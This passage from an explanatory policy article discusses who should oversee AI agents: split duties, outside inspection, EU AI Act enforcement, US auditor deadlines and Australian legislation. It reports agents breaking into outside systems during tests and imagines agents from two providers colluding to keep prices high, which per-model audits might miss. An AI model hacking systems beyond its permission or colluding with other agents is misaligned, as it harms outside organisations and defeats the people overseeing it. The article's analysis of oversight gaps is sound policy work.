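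Dividing the duty according to what each party controls seems more workable than giving all of it to one party. The developer would be responsible for the model's tendencies and its own tests, the deployer for permissions and records, and a platform for patterns among its users. This would work reasonably well in the first two of Reid and colleagues' tiers, but in the third there may be no platform to take responsibility for those patterns.

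None of these parties should be the only judge of its own work, so there is a case for outside inspection. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed a break-in, and the company discovered the gap only because it was preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator. Public information is a poor substitute for inspection. Reid and colleagues note that incident databases include only failures that have become public, and that companies worried about their reputations are reluctant to report the rest.

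Companies might tell a regulator in confidence information they would not publish. In October Anthropic withheld the names of affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Inspection also requires people who know what to look for. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to provide the necessary expertise and money, and that occasional checks don't equip regulators to oversee agents effectively. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised a similar concern about the government's plans, asking, "Where are those people in the plan?" PM&C recommends exploring staff exchanges with AI companies. These would give officials useful experience but could make them more sympathetic to the companies they oversee.

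### Powers and commitments in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

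On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to penalise the companies for the break-ins.

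Responsibility for enforcing the AI Act is also divided between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents make it harder to tell which body is responsible, and that this could delay intervention. Article 14's requirements for human oversight are not yet in force.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies in the United States (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may be hired before they have a common standard to apply.

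Australia's plans are less advanced. The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Information Age reports that a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Kwon said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting system.

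None of these measures appears to directly address interactions between different companies' agents. The Commission's powers apply to models and their providers, so it could examine how copies of one model behave together. But if agents running on two providers' models kept prices high, examining each model separately might not reveal the problem. An auditor hired by one American company would normally have the same difficulty because it would have access to only one side.

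Mandatory incident reporting comes closest to covering such interactions, because a regulator could compare reports from both companies. But each company would first have to recognise its own side of the exchange as an incident. In the chair example, the manufacturer would have nothing to report until the retailer refused to pay.
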